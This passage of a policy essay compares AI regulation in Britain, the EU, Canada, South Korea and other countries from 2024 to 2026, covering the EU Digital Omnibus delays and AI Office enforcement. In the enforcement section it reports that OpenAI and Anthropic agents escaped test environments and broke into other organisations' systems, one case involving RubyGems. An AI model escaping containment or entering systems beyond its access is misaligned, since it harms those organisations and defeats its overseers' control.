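| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Nothing in Narayan's October statement |
| Statutory access to models | Voluntary access for AISI; under the cyber clause, possible tests of models used in essential services |
| Independent verification of safety claims | A promise to explore how British hardware expertise could help |
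| Controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Nothing in the October statement |
| Evidence of safety before release | An appeal to companies to hold back systems they cannot control |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Possible reporting of AI incidents and near misses under the cyber bill |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Ministers were exploring powers on national security grounds |
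| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Nothing in the October statement |
| Liability and redress | Nothing in the October statement |
| Protection for whistleblowers | An appeal to companies to listen to their own scientists |

The first gap includes the risk thresholds that ministers had promised to work on at Seoul. The second is roughly the one Labour's short bill would have filled. The committee also wanted a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. It argued that none of these would be enough without the others. That is probably true, but needing them all together makes the programme easier to put off, as Kyle's comprehensive bill had shown.

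The committee also argued that safety law would help growth. Citing OECD estimates, it suggested that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but said that people and businesses would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted it. The argument is reasonable, and useful to MPs dealing with a government that had delayed the law in the name of growth. However, people had taken up AI very quickly without such a law, so the committee needed to show that a lack of trust was holding them back.

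### Reynolds and the access argument

On 6 December Reynolds rejected the idea of such a law in a BBC interview. The timing was awkward, because the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had just called for testing before release to become the norm, and Burnham had recently told MPs that AI had reached a tipping point (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Reynolds objected to making testing a legal duty, though not to testing itself, because Britain might as a result have "lost access to the frontier models".

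Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports Reynolds as arguing that a British law is limited in what it can do because frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China. If Britain alone required independent tests, a developer could avoid them by releasing its model everywhere else. British firms would then lack a tool their competitors had, and the developer would still build the same model. Reynolds said that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules.

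Losing timely access to the best models could itself be a danger. Smith gives the example of someone who used OpenAI's tools to discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. Attackers will look for such flaws with the best models they can get, so a country whose defenders have to wait for those models is less safe, whatever its law was meant to achieve.

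Officials also feared that a new regulator would make AISI lose its early access to American models for testing, the Guardian reported. This was separate from Reynolds's concern, which was about the models that British people and businesses can use. AISI's access is valuable. Its testers had found, for example, that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. If companies stopped cooperating because the government had tried to compel them, Britain would know less about the risks.

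The best available figures on the first worry come from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Smith reports that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. Companies do hold models back from some markets, but Britain experienced delays even without a frontier AI law. The EU had such a law, along with several other digital laws, and more than four-fifths of releases still arrived there on time. The difference of four percentage points is a disadvantage, but it is far short of losing access to frontier models.

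Reynolds could reply that the comparison makes Britain's position look stronger than it is. The EU has more than six times as many people, so a company will accept rules there that it would reject in a smaller market. Compulsory government testing before release would also be more intrusive than the AI Act, under which developers of the most capable models do their own evaluations. Both points have some force. The risk could be larger than the European figures suggest, but neither point establishes how large it is.

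### Byrne's reply

According to Constantin, Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A country can regulate a product without hosting the factory that makes it. Britain applies its own safety rules to imported cars and medicines, and the EU applies the AI Act to American models on the same principle. Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law is therefore wrong as a statement about legal power.

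Britain also has at least one frontier developer it could regulate. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, although it belongs to an American company. AISI was testing one of DeepMind's models, Gemini 4 Argon, when Narayan made his statement in October.

Byrne's answer does not settle the access argument, because a company can comply with a law on sales by not selling in Britain. The merits of such a law depend on how many developers would leave Britain or delay releases there, for how long, and what Britain would gain in return. Neither man offered an estimate. The law would also address some of the committee's ten gaps better than others. It could require evidence of safety before a company offers a model to British customers, but it could do little about an accident during training in California or a Chinese model that anyone can download. The committee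 acknowledged that most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction and that open models are difficult to control once released.

The government had also undermined Reynolds's case in two ways before he made it. If Smith reads the October clause correctly, ministers had asked Parliament for power over foreign developers and had apparently judged that the companies would tolerate it. Narayan had also told MPs in his October statement that officials had spent weeks working with the laboratories and the American government "to retain access" for AISI to unreleased models. Britain's access was therefore already uncertain when it had no frontier AI law.

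This weakens the argument for relying on goodwill, at least for AISI. Britain would lose little by imposing a legal duty if developers kept submitting their models under it. If they would stop, then they cooperate only while they are free to refuse, and they are most likely to refuse when they expect a test to go badly. A company can have respectable reasons to accept a test but resist a law, such as the fear that 50 other governments will each want a test of their own. A minister could find out which companies would object, and to what, by publishing a draft of the short bill. No government had done so since Labour first promised the law in 2024.

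## What the European Union postponed and what it kept

Unlike Britain, the European Union already had a law for frontier developers when its politics changed. In July 2026 it postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems by at least a year. It left the duties of frontier developers almost untouched and gave its regulator in Brussels more power.

### A new Parliament and a "simplification revolution"

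Europeans elected a new Parliament in June 2024, a few weeks before the AI Act entered into force. The centre-right European People's Party remained the largest group, with 188 of 720 seats. The Greens and the liberals lost seats, and the groups further right gained enough that the People's Party could in principle pass laws with their support alone. But Ursula von der Leyen, whose Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, stayed on as Commission president. The leadership changed much less than in London, and less than her programme did.

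Her new priority was to simplify EU law. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the Council of the EU, traces this to October 2024, when heads of government asked for action on two reports about Europe's economy, by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. A month later in Budapest, they called for a "simplification revolution". From February 2025 the Commission proposed ten "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws at once, on subjects including farming, defence, chemicals and cars. The AI changes were part of the seventh package, so they are weak evidence that the EU had turned against AI safety in particular.

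The AI Liability Directive was the first AI proposal the European Union dropped. The Commission had proposed it in 2022 to help people who sued over harm caused by AI. It would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty, the judge could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. One of the Commission's examples was a job applicant whom recruitment software had discriminated against.

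On 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement. Claimants can still use national law and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software. The revised directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination alone.

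Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in the AI Act in June 2025. The next month, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply that August, but less than five months after Regnier's reply, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

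### From a moving start date to a fixed one

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. It proposed delaying the high-risk rules until the Commission had confirmed that technical standards and other guidance were ready. Companies would then have six months to comply for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and twelve months for AI in regulated products. If the Commission never gave that confirmation, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

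Members of the European Parliament objected to the moving date. They wanted fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to a Parliament press release, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The objection was fair, because a company can't easily plan for a duty without knowing which year it begins. But legislators fixed the dates at the two backstops in the Commission's proposal, so every company got the longest delay the Commission had suggested, even if the standards arrive early.

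| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions |
| April 2026 | Parliament and the Council fail to agree |
| 7 May 2026 | They reach a provisional agreement |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts the law |
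| 24 July 2026 | The law appears in the Official Journal |
| 27 July 2026 | It enters into force |

The June date comes from the European Parliament's resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the count comes from Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records the adoption on 29 June. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports the failed attempt in April.

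Support in Parliament fell between March and June, and more than a quarter of the members who took part in the final vote abstained. The two votes were on different texts, so the drop may reflect dislike of the compromise with governments more than of the delay. Swedish members backed the final text by 19 votes to 2, while Belgian members backed it by 14 to 3 with 4 abstentions, according to the roll call in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

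KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a contested late amendment that took AI in machines out of the AI Act's ordinary high-risk rules. The Commission must instead write requirements for such AI under the EU's separate machinery law by August 2028.

The law delaying the high-risk rules entered into force six days before the first of them were due to start. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had already paid for compliance, while competitors that had bet on a delay had saved the money.

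### A hiring tool, a medical device and a frontier model

The Omnibus affected different products very differently.

| Product | Original start of the main duties | Start after the Omnibus | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that screens CVs | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| A new frontier model | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |

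A company that sells CV-screening software now has until December 2027 to check its training data for bias, document how the system works, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee it. Discrimination and privacy law still protect applicants in the meantime, but an applicant rejected by the software may never learn why, and would need the documentation and logs to bring a claim. The Commission had already withdrawn the liability proposal that would have helped applicants obtain them.

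For some products the delay will last longer than 16 months. The AI Act exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Legislators confirmed in the Omnibus that a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. A vendor that launches its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements for as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Software changes often, so many vendors will lose the exemption within a few years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

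The medical device is a milder case because software that reads X-rays already has to satisfy EU law on medical devices, and an independent body must approve the riskier products before sale. Patients will wait another year for the AI Act's additional protection against problems such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and they may not get all of it even then. The Commission can limit AI Act requirements that overlap with equivalent ones in device law, provided this doesn't lower the overall level of protection. It has until August 2027 to decide which ones.

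When legislators revised the Act's timetable, they postponed the dates for high-risk systems but kept those for general-purpose models, so frontier developers got no extra time. A company that released a model with systemic risk after August 2025 had to meet its duties from the start. Developers of older models still have until August 2027 to comply.

The delay therefore mainly affected product safety and people who face decisions by AI in areas such as employment, education and migration. The rules closest to the concerns raised at the Bletchley Park summit stayed in force. This makes the change in Europe hard to describe as either a general retreat from AI safety or a shift from speculative dangers to present ones.

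The frontier rules affect few companies, most of them foreign, whereas any European business that makes or uses recruitment software could have duties under the high-risk rules. Mistral, a French frontier developer, was one of the few European firms with a direct interest in both. Politicians who wanted to relieve European firms therefore had much more to gain by postponing the high-risk rules, so keeping the frontier rules does not necessarily mean that they feared losing control of AI.

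### Did late standards force the delay?

EU legislators wrote that the delay was needed because standards, guidance and national regulators were all late, and starting on time would have raised costs without good reason. If that is the whole explanation, the new Parliament and the simplification programme had little to do with the delay.

A harmonised standard turns a legal duty into technical steps. For example, the AI Act requires the data behind a hiring tool to be sufficiently representative, and a standard can specify which checks the vendor should run. A company that follows the standard is legally presumed to have met the duty. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to finish by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that in the spring of 2026 several drafts were out for public consultation and others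 were in final approval.

National governments were late too. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for enforcement. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, which cites a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. A rejected job applicant in a country without a working regulator would have gained rights that nobody was ready to enforce.

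The EU has postponed rules for this kind of reason before. In 2023 it gave medical device makers several more years to comply with a new law, largely because there were too few approved bodies to certify their products. That delay came before the 2024 elections, under a Parliament that was not generally seen as deregulating AI.

The treatment of general-purpose models also fits the explanation. European companies had asked for a pause in both the general-purpose and the high-risk rules. The EU started the general-purpose rules on time, with a code of practice ready by July 2025, but postponed the high-risk rules, for which it had no finished standards. The comparison is imperfect because the general-purpose rules already applied when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and suspending a law is harder than postponing one.

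But late standards do not explain everything in the Omnibus, and the Commission was partly responsible for the lack of readiness. Standards are voluntary, and a company can comply by other means. The Act also allows the Commission to write substitute specifications if the standards organisations are late, but it did not do so in time. The Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk was due by February 2026, but the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that draft guidelines coincided with the final text of the Omnibus.

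Several of the amendments did not concern timing. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now need only take measures to help them learn. Legislators extended concessions for small businesses to somewhat larger ones. They also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that AI which only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as high-risk unless its failure would endanger people. These changes, some of which may be sensible, came from the simplification programme and did not depend on whether the standards were finished.

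Civil society groups had opposed the delay from the beginning. In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions called the wider digital package, which also covered privacy law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Opponents of the delay argued that companies had known their duties since 2024, that they could test a system for bias without a standard, and that postponement rewarded the firms and governments that had prepared least. They also argued that it would harm the people affected by the systems, who were not responsible for the failure to prepare.

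Large firms with legal departments could have managed without standards. A start-up with ten employees would have found this harder, because it would have had to guess what a regulator would later accept. On balance, the lack of standards and regulators made some delay reasonable by 2026, but legislators did not have to give every company the maximum delay. They could have kept an earlier start date that would apply if the standards were ready.

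The critics won some concessions. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register AI systems that they use in a listed area but judge not to be high-risk. Legislators kept a simpler version of this requirement, so outsiders can still see which companies have exempted themselves.

### New bans and a larger AI Office

The Omnibus also made the AI Act stricter in some respects. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Agence Europe links the ban on non-consensual sexual images to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

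The bans cover systems that companies design for these purposes. They also cover a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. A company may still sell a capable image model if it makes a serious effort to prevent this use and corrects the failures it learns about. The EU introduced these bans, which address a present harm, in the same law that postponed most of its other protections against present harms.

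The more important addition for frontier AI expands the authority of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators have now also made the office the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT itself, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep responsibility for some areas, including law enforcement, border control and the courts.

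For these systems, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and order access to the system. It can make a company's offer to change its behaviour legally binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. British ministers had spent two years avoiding powers of this kind, and the AI Office did not have them when the Commission started to simplify its rules.

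Legislators also required the office to have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so they guaranteed no money. Stan (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies. The developers that the office supervises are among the richest companies in the world.

### The code of practice

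The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not explain in detail how. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides that detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, and a longer chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

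The safety chapter is the closest thing in law to the commitments companies made at Seoul. Developers that sign it must write a safety framework and examine four dangers in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, and explain what they will do if a model exceeds those levels. Each company sets its own limits, as at Seoul, but a regulator can now ask it to explain them.

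Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the code's signatories by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. The leading Chinese developers were not among the signatories. Mistral had asked for a pause in the rules that same summer, so its decision to sign suggests that it could accept them.

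Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a developer that refuses to sign, such as Meta, must still show in some other way that it has met the same legal duties. Signing does not prove compliance either. The Omnibus describes the codes as having "limited legal effect", and it removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act, which could have given the code general validity across the EU. Removing this power was the clearest loosening of the frontier rules in the Omnibus, though a small one.

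### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could do little to enforce companies' duties because its powers over models did not begin until 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand information from a developer and evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also tell a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

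Mätzler writes that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside testers, and how they monitored a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

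These routine questions came after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed during the summer that their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. On 11 September Regnier, the spokesman who had ruled out a pause a year earlier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

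On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed the requests without naming any company. She said one question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

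In another case, the Commission admitted that OpenAI had failed to submit a required incident report, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The incident took place in May, when OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The duty to report incidents is one of the Act's main advantages over voluntary promises, but it did not work in this case.

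By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a company or restricted a model under these powers. Four months is a short time to build a case that will survive in court, so this does not show that the Commission was unwilling to act. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests necessary but not enough to enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the original law, told Soares that the office had the powers it needed but lacked political backing, resources and technical expertise.

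Some lawyers doubt that the office has the powers. The AI Act regulates products, and most of it applies once a company puts a product on the market. It excludes research and testing before that point. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act's definition of such testing describes a planned trial, not a model unexpectedly breaking out of a simulation. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing.

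The Commission believes developers must manage systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. This is the more sensible reading of the frontier rules' purpose, because a developer that had to control a dangerous model only after releasing it could do most of the harm beforehand. But a court will also consider the Act's wording, which fairly plainly excludes testing.

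Under the code of practice, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to reassess their risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable. Because both sell other models in Europe, the AI Office can ask whether they have kept those promises without first settling whether the Act covers the escaped agents. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators could go as far as restricting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. He considered restricting a model's availability on the market one of the Act's strongest tools, but noted that a company could respond that it had fixed the problem, or had shut the model down and switched to another.

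## Whether elections or outside pressure drove the change

Britain failed to pass a law regulating frontier AI developers after electing a party that had promised one, and the European Union kept its AI law after electing a Parliament further to the right. Neither result is what we would expect if elections drove AI policy. Washington and the American AI companies may have left other governments little choice, or competition for growth and investment may have led them all to change their policies at about the same time. Each explanation has different implications for which countries would change their policies and when.

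### Three explanations

Elections may have driven the change because the early agenda depended heavily on particular leaders. Rishi Sunak convened the Bletchley summit, Joe Biden signed the American executive order, and Yoon Suk Yeol co-hosted the Seoul summit. Fumio Kishida of Japan launched the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced voluntary principles for AI developers. Six of the ten countries whose leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration had new leaders within thirteen months: Britain, Japan, the United States, Canada, Germany and South Korea. A new leader gets little credit for keeping a predecessor's voluntary promise and little blame for dropping it. If turnover was the cause, those six countries should have changed their positions more than the countries that kept their leaders.

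People who attribute the shift to pressure from Washington think only one of those six changes mattered. Most frontier developers are American, and the US government can threaten tariffs or restrict exports of advanced chips. A government elsewhere might want strict rules but decide against them to avoid those penalties. If this explanation is right, policy should have changed after Donald Trump's election in November 2024, and rules that bind American companies should have been dropped first.

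*The trends that shaped the Paris AI Action Summit*, published by the consultancy Public First after the summit, argued that competition drove the change. Between 2023 and 2024 many more people began using AI, which made its benefits easier to see just as governments wanted growth and cheaper public services. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that made advanced AI look less expensive to build, and countries such as India saw an opportunity for their own companies. Public First expected "almost all the major countries" to scale back their plans for regulation. It had done research on the economic benefits of technology with Microsoft and Google Cloud, so it was not neutral, but its forecast was better than most. If competition was the cause, governments should have changed course together, whoever led them, and some should have done so before Trump's election.

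### What Washington said and did

JD Vance set out the new American position in Paris on 11 February 2025. In Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and hoped to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's discussions. He had heard that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said America "cannot and will not accept that."

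His examples were the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and disinformation on online platforms. Neither has much to do with frontier AI. He still asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it.

Vance spoke too late to have shaped the summit's text. A draft without risk thresholds had leaked a week earlier, and France's AI commission had argued for a different agenda in March 2024, eight months before Trump's election. The French hosts also kept the passages on sustainability and the United Nations, which they would probably have cut if they had been trying to please Washington.

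A year later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI outright. He argued that policies built on "speculative risks" protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought fear had held back for decades. Governance "must be local", he said, and should deal with particular uses and sectors. Taken literally, that would let every country write its own strict law, but the administration had spent the previous year attacking Europe for doing so.

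*Trump II vs. Digital Governance* (Velliet, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, reports that Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies. It also reports that the State Department told its European embassies to lobby over the Digital Services Act, and in December 2025 banned Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners from entering the United States. American officials also denounced the AI Act by name during that year's trade talks, according to Euronews (2025). Bloomberg Government's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025) reports that Washington refused to lower its tariffs on European steel and aluminium unless the EU eased some of its rules. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, replied that Europe had adopted those rules democratically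 and would protect them.

The pressure had some effect. The EU fined Apple and Meta a total of €700 million, Google €2.95 billion and X €120 million in 2025, but delayed the first two decisions because of trade talks. Canada and India repealed their digital services taxes. According to figures Velliet cites, worldwide activity on such taxes fell by half in the eight months after Trump threatened retaliation in February 2025, compared with the eight months before.

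But frontier AI was not the main target. Velliet found that more than 60% of American officials' posts on X against European regulation were about censorship or free speech. When members of Congress asked Trump for a trade investigation in July 2026, they named the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

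The EU's choice of which AI Act rules to postpone is better evidence. American companies had reason to dislike the whole act. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, a commentary for the Washington think tank ITIF, Nagrath (2026) argues that it burdens them disproportionately and could help China catch up. But the duties on frontier models fall mostly on American companies, so if the EU had been giving in to Washington, it would have postponed those duties before the high-risk rules.

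American companies also gained from the delay because they sell high-risk systems too. Velliet thinks Washington's influence is hard to separate from Europe's own priorities. Those priorities also favored delay. CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules* describes leaders in Brussels who broadly accepted that regulation was not helping innovation but did not want to look as if they were yielding to outside pressure.

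American opposition has mattered more to international agreements than to national laws, because an agreement on frontier AI means little without the country that builds most of it. The EU seems to agree. After Trump's party lost the midterm elections in November 2026, it renewed its push for a global AI pact, hoping a weaker president would be easier to persuade, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). That month the United States was trying to turn the Pax Silica alliance into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries worried about the pact's vague definitions, its wording on superintelligence and their freedom to regulate.

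### Why a small market has little leverage

A government's power over a foreign company depends on what the company would lose by leaving. CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* explains that the EU has so much power because its market is too big for companies to give up. Companies comply with EU rules and often apply them elsewhere too, since running several versions of a product is expensive. Scholars call this the Brussels effect.

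Small countries are in a worse position because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If a compulsory safety test costs a developer $50 million in work and delay, whichever country requires it, the expense is worthwhile in a market that brings in $2 billion a year but not in one that brings in $40 million. A developer that leaves the smaller market gives up a small part of its sales, while the country loses some of the best models available.

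Britain is a much larger market than the one in this example, but it has a milder version of the same problem. Ritchie and colleagues point out that it has neither America's direct influence over the AI industry nor the EU's power to shape markets. Even the EU cannot keep every firm in its market. Vance said some smaller firms had blocked European users to avoid the GDPR. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that countries without frontier developers also have little diplomatic leverage, so nothing forces the United States to coordinate with them.

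The easiest way for a small country to regulate AI is to copy a larger jurisdiction. If it requires the same tests and documents as the EU, developers have little extra to do and little reason to leave. American officials have tried to deter countries from doing this. The US trade office threatened fees and restrictions on EU services, and in a passage quoted by CEPA it promised a "similar approach" to countries that pursue "an EU-style strategy".

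Washington has also used trade agreements. Signed deals with Argentina, El Salvador, Guatemala, Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia commit those countries not to discriminate against American digital services, although none had entered into force when CSIS reviewed them. Indonesia was the largest economy to accept, at about $1.4 trillion. Brazil and South Korea were still pursuing rules for online platforms despite American objections. The clauses were aimed at digital taxes and competition law, and nobody has tested whether a frontier AI law would count as discrimination. Washington could easily argue that it would, because most of the companies affected would be American.

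### Canada, South Korea, Germany and Japan

In Canada, a change of prime minister seems at first to explain the change in AI policy. Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The act would have placed duties on "high-impact" systems, and ministers later proposed to cover general-purpose systems as well. The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament suspended. Mark Carney took over in March and did not revive it. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

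A year later, Carney's AI strategy focused on jobs, sovereignty and adoption and gave few details on safety, according to Ha's *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (2026). *Do Neoliberals Dream of AI Growth?* (2026), a left-wing critique in Perspectives Journal, describes Carney's "clearly neoliberal orientation" as a break with the Trudeau years.

But Trudeau had failed to pass the bill in two and a half years, and the Liberals stayed in power after he left. His departure determined when the bill died, but it might well have died even if he had stayed.

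Carney's government then changed direction without an election. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, Solomon said he had talked to other countries about an organisation for AI safety (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). That week Canada was one of 20 countries at the United Nations that called for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States was rejecting regulation (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). By 3 December Solomon was describing a global safety board as urgent (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). None of the three explanations predicts this reversal. The incidents probably explain it better, which suggests that governments also respond to how dangerous AI looks at the time.

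South Korea is the hardest case for all three. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon for declaring martial law. Lee Jae-myung won the election that followed, promising to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. The Act still took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, to identify and reduce risks and to have a system for handling safety incidents.

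Turnover made little difference in South Korea partly because Lee's party already controlled the Assembly and had supported the Act. American pressure did not stop the law either, even though South Korea depends on the United States for its defence and had signed a technology agreement with it. The British version of that agreement, which Velliet quotes, commits governments to "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". Competition may explain why the law is so mild. Much of it promotes the AI industry, the government promised at least a year without fines, and the largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a frontier developer would barely notice.

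Germany's policy on frontier models hardly changed when Friedrich Merz replaced Olaf Scholz as chancellor in May 2025. In November 2023 Scholz's government had joined France and Italy in trying to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, though it later accepted the AI Act. Merz leads a different party but inherited the same EU law. In November 2025 Germany and France asked for a year's delay to the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Both chancellors wanted to protect European industry, and neither made frontier safety a priority.

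Japan's policy shifted further, although the Liberal Democratic Party held the premiership under Kishida and his first two successors. In February 2024 a party working group drafted a law that would have imposed duties on developers of designated frontier models, with penalties for noncompliance. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025 under Shigeru Ishiba, contains no penalties. It lets the government investigate harmful uses and give guidance, but its main purpose is to increase AI research and adoption, in which officials thought Japan was falling behind. Japan continued its safety work, and Brookings reports that a second version of the Hiroshima process's reporting framework for companies was under way in early 2026.

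### France, India and Australia

Emmanuel Macron has remained France's president since the Bletchley summit, although the country has had several prime ministers. He tried to weaken the AI Act's rules on powerful models, a change that would have helped Mistral, before Trump returned to office and before DeepSeek became famous. The Paris summit made French priorities more visible but did not change them much.

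Narendra Modi has led India since 2014. On 1 March 2024 his government told technology platforms to get official permission before releasing AI models that were unreliable or insufficiently tested. Start-ups and investors objected, and officials dropped the requirement two weeks later, eight months before Trump's election. The government was worried more about misleading answers than catastrophe, so this was not quite a frontier safety rule, but it did require approval before release. In November 2025 the government published guidelines that relied on existing laws and proposed no new AI law.

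Australia is the strongest evidence against electoral turnover as the cause, because its policy changed while the same government stayed in power. In September 2024 Anthony Albanese's Labor government proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing and human oversight, for AI in high-risk settings and for the most capable general-purpose models. Albanese won re-election in May 2025 with a larger majority, which gave him more power to pass the guardrails. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing them until officials had looked for gaps in existing law. The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped them and relied instead on existing laws and regulators, together with a new AI safety institute.

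The Albanese government in Australia and Keir Starmer's government in Britain were both centre-left, and both considered binding AI rules in 2024 and put them aside in 2025. Starmer's government had just come to power in 2024, while Albanese's had been in office for two years.

### Comparing the eight countries

The table adds Britain to the seven. A country counts as having moved if its government, or the party leading it, proposed binding rules for advanced AI and later dropped, weakened or failed to deliver them.

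| Country | Leader since mid-2024 | Before | After | Moved away from binding rules? | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
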